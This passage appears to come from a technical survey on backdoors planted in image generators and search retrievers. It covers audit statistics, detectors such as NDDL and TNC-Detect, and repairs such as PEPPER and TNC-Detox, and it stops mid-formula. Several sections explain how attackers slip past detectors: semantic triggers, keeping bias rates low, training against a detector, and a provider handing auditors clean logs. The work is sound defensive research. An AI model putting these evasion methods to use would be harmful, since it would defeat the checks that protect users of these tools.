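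### Attribute rates and the judge's mistakes

Testers usually measure skew in generated images by an attribute rate, the share of images that show some detail. They have to subtract the clean model's rate, which depends on the exact prompt. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of faces, using phrases such as "a person", "one person" and "a human being". The balance between men and women differed markedly from phrase to phrase. A tester who gave a tampered model and a clean one slightly different prompts could mistake the effect of the wording for tampering.

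With thousands of pictures to check, another model nearly always decides whether each one shows the detail. Teo and colleagues tested how much that model's errors matter. They paid people to label about 9,000 pictures from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, then compared the true rates with automatic classifiers' estimates. Even the best classifier, which was about 97% accurate, misstated the rate by 5% of its true value. They note that this error is larger than the 2.35% improvement reported for one earlier method of making generators fairer.

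A short formula explains how the errors arise. Let p be the true rate, a the share of pictures with the detail that the judge recognises, and b the share of pictures without it that the judge correctly rejects. Then

measured rate = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

The first term counts the correct detections and the second counts the false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (measured rate − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1).

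Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time, both on pictures that contain the detail and on pictures that don't. A clean generator that draws the detail in 12.0% of pictures will measure at 15.8%, because false alarms on the other 88% outnumber missed detections. A tampered generator with a true rate of 64.6% will measure at 63.1%, so the difference shrinks from 52.6 points to 47.3. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by a + b − 1, where a and b are the judge's accuracy on pictures with and without the detail. This factor is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing, so the attack looks weaker than it is.

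Teo and colleagues built a correction on this formula, called CLEAM. With the best classifier, it reduced the error from 4.98% to 0.62%. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, with CLIP as the classifier, the error fell from 9.14% to 0.05%, even though they had measured CLIP's accuracy on a separate set of celebrity photographs.

Error rates do not always carry over so well. Naseh and colleagues compared LLaVA with human reviewers on 500 pictures for the backdoor that gives Einstein a top hat. Both found hats in 367 pictures (73.4%), but they disagreed on 48 (9.6%). For the totals to match, LLaVA must have missed 24 hats and reported 24 that were not there, which is a false alarm on 18% of the 133 hatless pictures. At that rate, LLaVA would find top hats in at least 18% of pictures from any generator, yet it found them in only 6.9% of the clean generator's pictures. It must therefore have had a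 lower false-alarm rate on clean pictures, perhaps because they seldom contained other hats that it could mistake for top hats. Applying the correction with the 18% figure would give the clean generator an impossible negative rate of hats. Testers should therefore have people check a sample from each model.

An attribute rate also requires the tester to know which detail to count. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *On the Fairness, Diversity and Reliability of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, avoid this by measuring how varied the pictures are. They generate many pictures from a single word, compare the embeddings of every pair, and calculate

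diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs.

If nearly every picture of a drink shows the same brand, the pictures resemble each other and score low on diversity. In a generator with the brand backdoors described earlier, "drink" scored 0.150 and "burger" 0.177. But some words naturally produce similar pictures. An untampered generator scored 0.133 for "elephant" and 0.097 for "toilet", both below the tampered score for "drink". Vice and colleagues argue that a low score is suspicious only for a broad concept, which should produce varied pictures. They also warn that the models other researchers use as judges may be biased. Their own score depends on CLIP embeddings, so it can miss differences the embeddings don't capture.

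Their paper uses "generative fairness" in yet another sense, to mean how little an image changes when the tester removes one word from the prompt. A generator could score well on this measure even if it drew every doctor as a man.

### How many pictures an audit needs

If the tester knows the trigger and the detail, and has a clean copy of the model, the audit is small. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which the two models draw the detail, and p̄ their average. The number of pictures needed from each model is

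n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a comparison of two identical models would give a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, at 80%. The table applies the formula to the rates that Naseh and colleagues measured.

| Words in the prompt | Tampered, % | Clean, % | Pictures per model |
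|---|---|---|---|
| "president" and "writing" (baldness and tie) | 64.6 | 12.0 | 13 |
| "Chinese" and "eating" | 68.8 | 43.9 | 62 |
| "professor" without "cinematic" | 59.7 | 14.7 | 17 |
| "Chinese" without "eating" | 42.6 | 32.1 | 332 |
| neither "professor" nor "cinematic" | 7.0 | 6.4 | about 27,000 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of pictures needed when samples are very small, and a standard correction raises it from 13 to 16. The pictures should also come from different prompts, because 16 pictures of one scene show only how the models handle that scene. Even so, a tester could finish the first audit in a few minutes.

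A real tester doesn't know the trigger. With 1,000 nouns and 500 verbs or adjectives, there are 500,000 possible pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 25,000 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the tester has to divide the 5% by 500,000, which gives a threshold of one in ten million and raises the 1.96 in the formula to 5.33. Detecting the backdoor on "president" and "writing" then requires 63 pictures per model for every pair, or 63 million in total. Detecting the one on "Chinese" and "eating" requires 300 million. At one second per picture, a single graphics processor would take two years for the first search and nearly ten for the second.

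Naseh and colleagues call such a search infeasible. That is true for a developer choosing between checkpoints, but a company with 1,000 processors could generate 63 million pictures in less than a day. If the company didn't know which of 1,000 possible details had been added, a judge such as LLaVA would have to answer 63 billion questions about those pictures, and the extra comparisons would require an even stricter threshold.

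Testing single words takes far fewer pictures when the backdoor leaks, meaning that one trigger word alone produces some of the effect. With the threshold corrected for testing 1,000 nouns, detecting the effect of "professor" requires 54 pictures per noun from each model. That makes 108,000 pictures in total, which take about 30 hours at one second each. But the backdoor that changed the colour of a president's wall raised the rate for "president" alone by only one percentage point, from 19.4% to 20.4%. Detecting that increase would take about 25,000 pictures per model for this one word, even without the stricter threshold.

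### What an unchanged average can hide

Clean scores are usually averages, and an average can stay the same while individual results change a lot. In the FairLess experiment with BLIP-2, the attack put an altered picture in the top five for 73.0% of queries, but the share of queries with the right picture in the top five fell only from 84.0% to 83.3%. As in the router example, the right result usually stayed on the list. With CLIP, the altered picture ranked first for 99.2% of queries, and top-five accuracy fell by less than four points.

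CLIPScore has a similar weakness. For prompts containing "professor" but not "cinematic", Naseh and colleagues measured an average score of 20.9 for both the tampered and the clean generator, despite the fourfold difference in how often the attacker's detail appeared.

Liu and colleagues also use averages to show that CareAttack leaves other queries alone. For each query that the attacker did not target, they count the right passages in the top five. They average these counts for both the original retriever and the edited one, and report the absolute difference between the two averages. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the difference was 0.0024 on HotpotQA and Natural Questions and 0.0209 on MS MARCO.

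Opposite changes cancel in this calculation. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 queries that have one right passage each.

| Right passage in the top five | Queries |
|---|---|
| With both retrievers | 700 |
| With the original only | 50 |
| With the edited one only | 48 |
| With neither | 202 |

The average count falls by 0.002, from 0.750 to 0.748, which is close to the figures for HotpotQA and Natural Questions. But the edit changed the outcome of 98 queries, nearly one in ten. The score also does not reflect changes that leave the number of right passages in the top five the same. The count would be the same if a right passage dropped from first place to fifth, losing 61% of its exposure, or if the other four passages were all new.

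The differences are also hard to interpret without the original average, which Liu and colleagues do not report for these queries. The last column below divides each difference by the nearest substitute, the average for the 100 target queries before the attack.

| Dataset | Difference, other queries | Average count, target queries before the attack | Relative change, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.0024 | 1.04 | 0.2 |
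| MS MARCO | 0.0209 | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| Natural Questions | 0.0024 | 0.28 | 0.9 |

On MS MARCO, the difference of 0.0209 might thus be 6% of all the right passages the retriever used to find. That is probably too high, because the target queries seem to have been harder than the others. When Liu and colleagues trained the other retriever, BGE-M3, with a LoRA adapter, the average for the other MS MARCO queries changed by 0.4273. If that was a fall, as seems likely, the average must have started at 0.4273 or higher. A similar starting point for Qwen3 would bring the 6% down to 5% or less. But the change can't have been much below 2%, because most MS MARCO queries have only one passage marked as right, so the average can't have been much above 1. A loss of 2 to 5% is modest, but larger than it looks when written as 0.0209.

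The small differences on HotpotQA and Natural Questions are more reassuring in that CareAttack's net effect on the Natural Questions average was no larger than PoisonedRAG's. PoisonedRAG leaves the retriever unchanged, but it shifted that average by up to 0.0039 because planted passages sometimes displaced correct ones. Before the repair step, however, CareAttack's edit had shifted the average by 0.0747. Liu and colleagues call the repair queries "metric-aligned", meaning that they chose them to match the way they would measure the result. A model trained to do well on one score can be expected to do well on it, so a tester learns more from a score the attacker did not prepare for.

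One such score is the share of queries for which the two retrievers return different top-five lists. Another is the number of correct passages lost and the number gained, reported separately. Both must be compared with the scores for a harmless update of the same model, because any retraining reshuffles some results.

None of these scores directly measures whether people would notice. Huang and colleagues' test with 24 people comes closest, but its participants knew to look for a bias and had the original pictures for comparison. An experiment closer to real use would give people a tampered tool for an everyday task without mentioning tampering, then ask whether anything had seemed odd. It would also need a group with an untampered tool, since some of those people would report something odd too.

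## Detecting and repairing tampered image generators

An operator who can't confirm where a generator came from can still limit the harm from a backdoor. Detectors check each prompt as the generator processes it and flag those that seem to contain a trigger. Most detectors assume the generator might be tampered with and don't try to determine whether it is. Repair methods make the trigger ineffective, either by rewriting prompts or by retraining the generator.

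### What a detector can observe

UFID is a black-box detector that uses only the finished pictures. It makes small random changes to the prompt, generates a picture for each version and compares the results. If a trigger replaces the whole picture, the results stay much the same however the rest of the prompt changes, while an ordinary prompt gives more varied pictures. UFID works badly when a backdoor alters only part of the picture. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured 91.9% accuracy for UFID on an attack that replaces the whole picture, but 50.9%, little better than guessing, on the BadT2I backdoor that adds a patch. UFID also requires more computation, since it typically generates four pictures per prompt. *BlackMirror* (2026), another black-box detector, looks for deviations between the prompt and the picture.

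T2IShield (2024) examines attention maps, which record how much each location in the picture draws on each word. For the prompt "a boat on a lake", the maps for "boat" and "lake" normally cover different areas. T2IShield relies on the finding that a trigger can make the maps of different words look alike. But Chew, Lu and colleagues report in *PEPPER* (2025) that this does not happen with EvilEdit, perhaps because EvilEdit redirects one phrase and leaves the other words working normally. Of the later detectors, *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks how the maps change from step to step, and *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) measures how the generator responds when the defender rescales its cross-attention.

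NaviT2I (2025) masks parts of the prompt and measures how much neuron activations change in the first denoising step. A trigger usually causes a larger change than an ordinary word. The method is quick, but it can miss a backdoor that takes effect in a later step. Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy at only 52.7% on one such attack.

Their own detector, TNC-Detect, uses the noise that the denoiser predicts at each step. Successive predictions normally change smoothly, and a trigger can make them jump. The detector calculates the mean squared difference D between the predictions at neighbouring steps. It flags a prompt if, at any step t that it checks,

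D > μₜ + kₜσₜ,

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of D at that step for 500 clean prompts.

TNC-Detect varies the multiplier k between 2.5 and 6, because a fixed value of 3 would cause too many false alarms. A normally distributed value exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations only 0.13% of the time, but over 30 independent steps, about 4% of ordinary prompts would cross that threshold at least once. TNC-Detect uses a small multiplier in the early steps, when most backdoors show up, and a larger one later.

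The fifth detector in the table is Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), which Li and colleagues published in September 2026.

| Detector | What it observes | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| UFID | Several finished pictures | Permission to submit prompts |
| T2IShield | Attention maps | Access to the generator's internals |
| NaviT2I | Neuron activations | Access to the generator's internals |
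| TNC-Detect | Predicted noise | Logs of the predicted noise, 500 clean prompts |
| NDDL | Attention, latents and predicted noise | Access to the generator's internals, a set of clean prompts |

Customers of an online service cannot access its internals, so UFID is the only one of these five they can run. Wang and colleagues imagine an auditor who receives the noise logs under a contract. That could work if the provider has unknowingly deployed a tampered model, but a provider who did the tampering could send logs from a clean generator instead. They also suggest running the detector inside secure hardware, but did not test this. The hardware would keep the provider's secrets from the auditor but would not prove that the logs came from the generator customers use.

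### How NDDL learns what is normal

The other detectors each look for a particular symptom of a backdoor. NDDL instead learns how generation proceeds for ordinary prompts and flags any prompt whose generation departs from that pattern, so in principle it needs no assumption about what a backdoor looks like.

The defender first runs a set of clean prompts through the suspect generator. At every denoising step, NDDL records the attention weights in the earliest cross-attention layer, the half-finished latent and the predicted noise. These records are too large to model directly, so it reduces each of them to four kinds of summary feature. One is the entropy of the attention weights,

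−Σ a log a,

which measures how widely a location spreads its attention over the words. If a location gives weights of 0.7 to "boat", 0.2 to "lake" and 0.1 to a third word, the entropy is 0.80. If a trigger drew all the weight to one word, it would be zero. Another feature is the curvature of the latent's path, |zₜ − 2zₜ₋₁ + zₜ₋₂|, which is zero when the latent changes by the same amount at two successive steps.

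Let rₜ be the list of features at step t. A small network G learns from the clean prompts how the features usually change, and predicts their next values:

r̂ₜ₊₁ = rₜ + G(rₜ, t).

The step number is one of the inputs because a change that is normal at one stage may be unusual at another. For a new prompt, the error at each step is

Eₜ = |rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁|² / d,

where d is the number of features. NDDL averages the error over windows of five steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. Suppose the error is normally 1, and a trigger raises it to 5 for five steps out of 50. The average over the whole run would rise only to 1.4, but the highest window would score 5. NDDL flags a prompt if its score exceeds the mean for clean prompts by a chosen number of standard deviations.

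NDDL can then look for the trigger by replacing each word of a flagged prompt with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "of", and recalculating the score. If replacing a word lowers the score enough, that word is probably part of the trigger. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this identified the exact trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a whole-sentence trigger.

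Li and colleagues also tested the three kinds of record separately on BadT2I. Attention alone gave 63.5% accuracy, the latent 59.5% and the predicted noise 58.7%, while all three together gave 99.0%. The low result for noise is odd because TNC-Detect uses only predicted noise and scored between 91% and 94% on BadT2I. NDDL's noise features even include the size of the change from one step to the next. The two groups used different prompts, but it is unclear whether that explains such a large gap.

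### Accuracy on five attacks

Li and colleagues tested the detectors against five attacks, using 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 triggered ones for each, drawn from a public collection of image-generation prompts. Four of the attacks are the text encoder, denoiser, cross-attention and adapter backdoors described earlier. The fifth, STEBA, is a faster way to plant a backdoor. Its inventors also built STEDF, a detector that combines spatial and temporal features. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where guessing would score 50%.

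| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 52.7 |
| T2IShield | 84.8 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| NaviT2I | 96.3 | 94.8 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| STEDF | 99.3 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 89.3 |
| NDDL | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 96.8 |

NDDL's lead over STEDF is small except on the STEBA attack. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, NDDL scored between 97.2% and 98.7%. STEDF again came close on every attack except STEBA, where it scored 83.3%.

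Results were worse on generators that use a transformer as the denoiser. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which Li and colleagues tested only with the Rickrolling attack, NDDL scored 91.2%, NaviT2I 83.8% and UFID 42.2%. NDDL made about five times as many errors as it did on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same attack. UFID did worse than guessing, and with 2,000 prompts the gap is far too large to be chance, so its assumption that triggered pictures vary less seems to fail on this model. On PixArt-α, another transformer, the three scored 92.3%, 85.5% and 52.5%.

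Wang and colleagues tested two versions of BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They adapted TNC-Detect to compare latents instead of noise predictions, and it scored 76.7% and 85.4%. NaviT2I scored 51% on both.

With equal numbers of ordinary and triggered prompts, accuracy is the average of the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags and the share of ordinary prompts that it lets through. An accuracy of 98.2% could mean that it caught every triggered prompt but also flagged 3.6% of ordinary ones, or that it missed 3.6% of triggered prompts and flagged no ordinary ones. Li and colleagues do not report the two rates separately, although an operator would need both.

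### The same detectors in another test

The older detectors did much worse when Wang and colleagues tested them in February 2026. The table compares their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the results from September 2026. Where it gives a range, they tested two versions of the detector or the attack.

| Detector | Attack | September 2026, % | February 2026, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | BadT2I | 71.5 | 50.9 to 58.9 |
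| UFID | EvilEdit | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| T2IShield | BadT2I | 84.8 | 49.6 to 51.6 |
| T2IShield | EvilEdit | 85.3 | 49.1 to 51.0 |
| NaviT2I | BadT2I | 96.3 | 74.5 to 91.4 |
| NaviT2I | EvilEdit | 94.8 | 63.4 |

When Wang and colleagues repeated the test of NaviT2I and EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score rose only to 66.1%, so the version of Stable Diffusion is not the reason.

TNC-Detect's accuracy of 74.4% against EvilEdit may be partly explained by triggers that fail. In the repair experiments, EvilEdit produced the attacker's object for only 46.8% of triggered prompts. If the same was true in the detection test, a perfect detector of working backdoors would flag 46.8% of the triggered prompts and none of the ordinary ones, for an accuracy of (46.8% + 100%) / 2 = 73.4%. TNC-Detect may therefore have caught nearly every trigger that worked. When a trigger fails, the user gets the right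 picture, so it is debatable whether leaving that prompt unflagged counts as a miss.

That makes the 98.5% for NDDL on EvilEdit harder to explain. Chew and colleagues found that EvilEdit never succeeded on 100 ordinary photo captions, which are longer than the bare "a photo of" prompts used to develop it. If EvilEdit also often failed on the prompts in the September test, NDDL must have flagged many triggers that had no visible effect. It might have detected traces of the backdoor that did not reach the picture, or reacted to the trigger phrase itself. Running the same prompts through an untampered generator would help settle which, since any alerts there would have to come from the phrase.

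Wang and colleagues also tested TNC-Detect against attackers who know about it. They first trained a backdoor with an added penalty on differences between successive noise predictions. This made TNC-Detect less accurate, but it also made the pictures much worse, with or without the trigger. They then tried to confine BadT2I to the last 40% of denoising, which TNC-Detect doesn't check, and the attack never succeeded. Ordinary users' settings caused more trouble. Stable Diffusion lets users choose how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and accuracy fell sharply when their setting differed from the one used for the clean baseline. An operator can avoid this by preparing a baseline for each setting.

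Other changes to an attack may be harder to counter. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that triggers based on meaning rather than particular words cut the detection rates of T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I to as low as 2 to 25.8%.

### When triggers are rare

In all these tests, half of the prompts contain a trigger. The share would usually be tiny in real use, and most alerts would then be false alarms even with a good detector.

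Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and a detector catches 95% of triggered prompts and raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary ones. Out of a million prompts, 100 contain the trigger, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary prompts. Only 95 of the 50,090 alerts, or about 0.2%, are for triggered prompts. The table shows how that share depends on the false-alarm rate.

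| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million prompts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1.8% | 17,998 | 0.5% |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

NDDL would fall roughly in the second row if its errors on Rickrolling were split evenly between missed triggers and false alarms. To reach the last row, a detector would have to wrongly flag only one ordinary prompt in 10,000. A test with 1,000 ordinary prompts can't establish that, because even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

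The number of alerts doesn't show whether the generator has been tampered with, either. In this example, a backdoor would raise the share of flagged prompts from 5% to 5.009%.

Finding the suspicious word could help more. If NDDL located the trigger correctly, nearly all of the 95 real alerts would point to the same word or phrase, while false alarms would be spread over many words unless some harmless but unusual word regularly caused them. An operator could then look for words that recur. Li and colleagues tested the trigger search only on prompts that contained a trigger, so their results don't show what it picks out in a false alarm.

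The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does with flagged prompts. Refusing them all would deny about 50,000 users their pictures in order to stop 95 triggers. Most users would lose little if the operator instead rewrote flagged prompts or sent them to another generator.

### Rewriting the prompt

PEPPER, which Chew and colleagues published in November 2025, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it. The new wording should have a different meaning but produce a similar picture, as when "latte coffee" becomes "beige beverage". The language model also adds a few details that suit the scene. PEPPER requires no access to the generator's weights.

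Phrases near the trigger in the embedding space tend to activate the backdoor too, so replacing the trigger with a close synonym may not be enough. When the trigger was "beautiful cat" and the attacker's target was a zebra, "pretty neko" (using the Japanese word for cat) still produced a zebra. Added details help because many backdoors weaken in longer prompts. In one test of EvilEdit with short prompts, the attack still succeeded every time after random synonym replacement and after plain paraphrasing, while PEPPER reduced its success rate to 1%.

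The main test used 100 photo captions for each of nine triggers. It used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the attacker's target, and FID to measure the quality of pictures from ordinary captions. The table lists five of the nine triggers. VillanDiffusion replaces the picture by tampering with the denoiser, and Textual Inversion gives the trigger the embedding of the attacker's object.

| Attack and trigger | Success with T2IShield, % | Success with UFID, % | Success with PEPPER, % | FID, T2IShield | FID, PEPPER |
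|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | 16 | 71 | 0 | 22.8 | 31.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 95 | 0 | 81 | 26.2 | 35.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, rare string | 34 | 7 | 3 | 37.8 | 36.4 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 40 | 33 | 0 | 24.1 | 32.1 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 4 | 3 | 3 | 22.8 | 32.1 |

The EvilEdit row can't be used to judge the defences, because that attack already failed on these captions without one. PEPPER worked very well against attacks on the text encoder. It did worst on "latte coffee", the phrase Chew and colleagues use to illustrate the method. They note that attacks on the denoiser often take over a wide range of related phrases, so the rewritten prompts may still have been too close to the original phrase.

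Over the nine triggers, FID (lower is better) averaged 34.2 with PEPPER's rewriting and 26.5 with T2IShield. Some of the difference may reflect the details PEPPER adds rather than worse pictures, since FID also rises when the pictures' content changes. Combining the two methods kept most of the benefit of rewriting with a lower FID. For the Armenian letter, the combination reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. Its FID was 23.7, probably because it left most ordinary prompts alone.

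The operator has to keep using PEPPER because it leaves the backdoor in the model. PEPPER also lets a language model choose details the user didn't request. For example, a user who asked for a latte might not want a beige drink on a table that the language model chose.

### Retraining the generator

The defender has to change the generator's weights to remove the backdoor itself. Several unlearning methods train the generator to treat a prompt with the trigger like the same prompt without it. One method copies the tampered generator and gives the copy the clean prompt. It then gives the original the prompt with the trigger and trains it to match the copy's noise predictions and attention maps. Wang and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the trigger.

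Another approach is to erase the suspicious phrase, but this can erase its ordinary meaning too. Wang and colleagues tested UCE, a method for editing concepts in the cross-attention matrices, on an EvilEdit backdoor that made the phrase "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. UCE mapped the phrase to empty text. The zebras nearly disappeared, but the phrase still didn't produce dogs, and FID on ordinary prompts rose from 36.3 to 112.4.

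Their own repair method, TNC-Detox, starts from one flagged prompt and doesn't need to know which part of it is the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions that contain the whole original prompt. A clean generator and the tampered one each draw a picture for every version. The tampered generator then trains on both sets, after the defender has added noise to the pictures. The loss is

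|n̂(clean picture) − n|² + λ cos(n̂(clean picture), n̂(tampered picture)),

where n is the noise added to the clean picture and n̂ is the tampered generator's prediction. The first term teaches it to denoise the clean picture even though the prompt contains the trigger. The second makes its predictions for the two pictures less alike, which disrupts the route to the attacker's picture. Training covers only the part of denoising in which TNC-Detect found anomalies, and takes about three minutes on one graphics processor.

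The table gives the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID compares pictures from ordinary prompts with those of the clean generator.

| Attack | Success before, % | Success after, % | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100 | 0 | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100 | 0 | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8 | 4 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Personalised backdoor | 92.9 | 2 | 54.8 | 35.1 |
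| Average | 84.9 | 1.5 | 42.9 | 42.4 |

The repair worsened FID by four to eight points for three of the four attacks. The average stayed level only because FID improved greatly for the last one, where the attack had moved the generator a long way from the original and the repair moved it back. On Stable Diffusion XL, the repair increased FID for all four attacks, by 0.1 to 6.4 points. ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, barely changed the average FID on version 1.4 but left an average success rate of 48.5%.

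TNC-Detox also depends on the flagged prompt being a real trigger. At the rates in the earlier example, an alert picked at random would have a 0.2% chance of being real. A person can check a flagged prompt by comparing the pictures that the suspect and clean generators produce for it. A zebra in place of a dog is obvious, but the check is much less reliable when the attacker has only changed how often a president is bald.

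Wang and colleagues argue that an operator who has a clean generator may still want to repair the tampered one, because switching would lose any further training the operator had done on its own data. The clean generator in their tests was an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, even when they repaired Stable Diffusion XL, so it does not have to be a copy of the model being repaired.

### Slanted details and moods

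The comparisons by Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do not include Backdooring Bias or Implicit Bias Injection. Both attacks leave the requested content in place, so the steps that generate the image may look ordinary and give detectors fewer signs of tampering.

Methods for removing bias don't solve this problem, because they usually require the defender to name the bias first, as Naseh and colleagues point out. OpenBias is more flexible because it uses a language model to suggest possible biases, then checks the images for them. But *AutoDebias*, citing tests by Naseh and colleagues, reports that OpenBias struggled to detect the details their backdoors add.

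*AutoDebias* tests a defence against this kind of attack directly. Its benchmark consists of 17 backdoors built with the method of Naseh and colleagues, each with two trigger words. The defender generates a few pictures from a suspect prompt, and a vision-language model lists details that the prompt didn't mention. It also suggests alternatives, such as a surgical cap in place of a bandana on a doctor. A detail counts as a bias if it appears in at least three pictures and

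share of pictures with the detail − expected share > 0.6.

The generator then trains on a loss computed with CLIP. The loss falls when CLIP detects the alternatives in the images and rises when it detects the suspect detail. A further term keeps the images close to the originals. *AutoDebias* reports 91.6% detection accuracy and a fall in the attack's success rate from 90% to negligible levels, with visual quality preserved.

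These results are promising, but the test was easier than real use. The defence starts from prompts that may contain the trigger, so it doesn't solve the problem of searching hundreds of thousands of word pairs. The detection test also excluded ambiguous pictures, because people selected ones that showed only the intended bias.

The threshold of 0.6 is also high. If the expected share is the clean generator's rate, only one of Naseh and colleagues' six backdoors, the one on the doctor's skin colour, exceeds the threshold on varied prompts. Some of the others could exceed it by chance in a sample of a few pictures. An attacker who kept the rate low, as Naseh and colleagues advise, would probably escape detection.

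The retraining could also overcorrect. Its stated objective is to make the suspect detail as rare as possible, but even an untampered generator makes the president bald with a red tie in 12% of its images of a president writing. Removing every such president would introduce a smaller bias in the opposite direction. Reporting the repaired generator's rate alongside the clean generator's would show whether this happens.

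The module that Huang and colleagues use to make pictures gloomier acts on every prompt. NDDL and TNC-Detect both learn what is normal by running clean prompts through the suspect generator, so if the module is active at that point, its effect becomes part of the baseline and later prompts will not stand out. A baseline from a clean copy of the same generator might reveal the shift, but ordinary retraining would also make the two generators differ. If the provider switches the module on only for some users, that comparison would fail unless the tester was one of them.

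## Protecting search models and the supply of weights

Few experiments test defences on a tampered retriever, and most of the defences tested filter questions or documents instead of examining the weights. An operator can also try to keep tampered weights out by checking where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it since.

### Three filters against BiasRAG

Bagwe and colleagues tested three defences. Query rewriting rewords each question before it reaches the retriever, which might remove the trigger. Data filtering removes suspect text. Perplexity filtering discards text that a language model finds improbable, because planted passages often read oddly. The table shows the rise in biased wording about the target group when the question contains the trigger.

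| Defence | Rise in biased wording, points | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.20 | ± 1.20 |
| Query rewriting | 60.80 | ± 5.10 |
| Data filtering | 62.55 | ± 2.33 |
| Perplexity filtering | 57.23 | ± 8.32 |

None of the three made a clear difference. Bagwe and colleagues write that the attack stayed above 59% throughout. The last row is an exception, but its small drop is well within the margin.

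The first row is a bigger problem because the same attack scored 90.05 in the main experiment, and Bagwe and colleagues don't explain why it starts from 59.20 here. They report the same 59.20 for planted passages with the original encoder. If the defence tests used that encoder, they did not involve a tampered retriever. This would also explain why rewriting the question had no effect. With the original encoder, biased wording rose by 49.28 points even without the trigger, so removing the trigger could have lowered the score by only about ten points.

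Perplexity filtering would probably fail against the full attack too, because the attacker writes the planted passages to read fluently. Rewriting might work better against a trigger that is a stray string of letters, but the attacker can switch to an ordinary phrase.

Bagwe and colleagues also recommend several measures that they did not test. One is to replace group names before retrieval, which would hide the target group from the encoder. But a retriever can hardly find the history of a religion if the question no longer names it. Another is to look for outliers among the retrieved passages. This could catch one planted passage among four genuine ones, but after a successful CareAttack, nearly all five passages are planted and agree with each other, so a genuine one would be the outlier.

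### Searching a collection for planted code

Li and colleagues tried three ways of finding an attacker's vulnerable snippets in a code search collection. Activation clustering groups the snippets' embeddings and looks for a group that stands apart. The spectral test finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and flags snippets that lie unusually far along it. KillBadCode learns which names and symbols normally occur together in code, then removes every snippet containing a name or symbol that looks out of place. The figures are the percentages of planted snippets each method found.

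| Word that sets off the backdoor | Activation clustering | Spectral test | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| given | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| file | 55 | 0 | 70 |
| get | 75 | 0 | 55 |

These methods found more than half of the planted code, but Li and colleagues don't report how much harmless code the methods removed. A filter that deleted 65% of the collection at random would also find 65% of the planted snippets. KillBadCode's successes seem to have been accidental, because it never flagged the names the attacker had inserted, and it flagged exactly the same names and symbols in a clean collection.

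Li and colleagues say that activation clustering found less of their planted code than of the code from earlier attacks. That was true for "given" and "file", but for "get" it found 75% of theirs and 72% of BadCode's. Each rate is an average over two settings. If each setting had the usual ten planted snippets, 65% means 13 out of 20, and 20 snippets are too few to show whether 55% and 75% really differ.

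All three methods look for planted code, so even a perfect one would leave the tampered retriever in place. The attacker could publish more vulnerable code and wait for the system to collect it. The methods would also fail to detect the backdoors by Xu and colleagues, which work on an unaltered collection.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

Developers often fine-tune a downloaded retriever on their own data, and might hope this erases a backdoor. Liu and colleagues tested this on the edited Qwen3 retriever by training a LoRA adapter on ordinary query-passage pairs, leaving out the 100 target queries. They kept the version that performed best on ordinary validation data. The table shows how many more of the 500 planted passages reached the top five after the attack than before it, and how much of that gain fine-tuning undid.

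| Dataset | Passages gained by CareAttack | Passages lost again in fine-tuning | Share of the gain that survived, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28 | 4 | 85.7 |
| MS MARCO | 297 | 55 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions | 228 | 13 | 94.3 |

The HotpotQA percentage rests on very few passages, so the other two rows are more informative.

The formula for the edit helps explain why so much survived. When a developer trains a matrix on an ordinary query with internal vector x, the matrix changes by a multiple of g xᵀ, where g is the direction in which the output should move. A target query with key k then moves by the same multiple of

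g (x·k).

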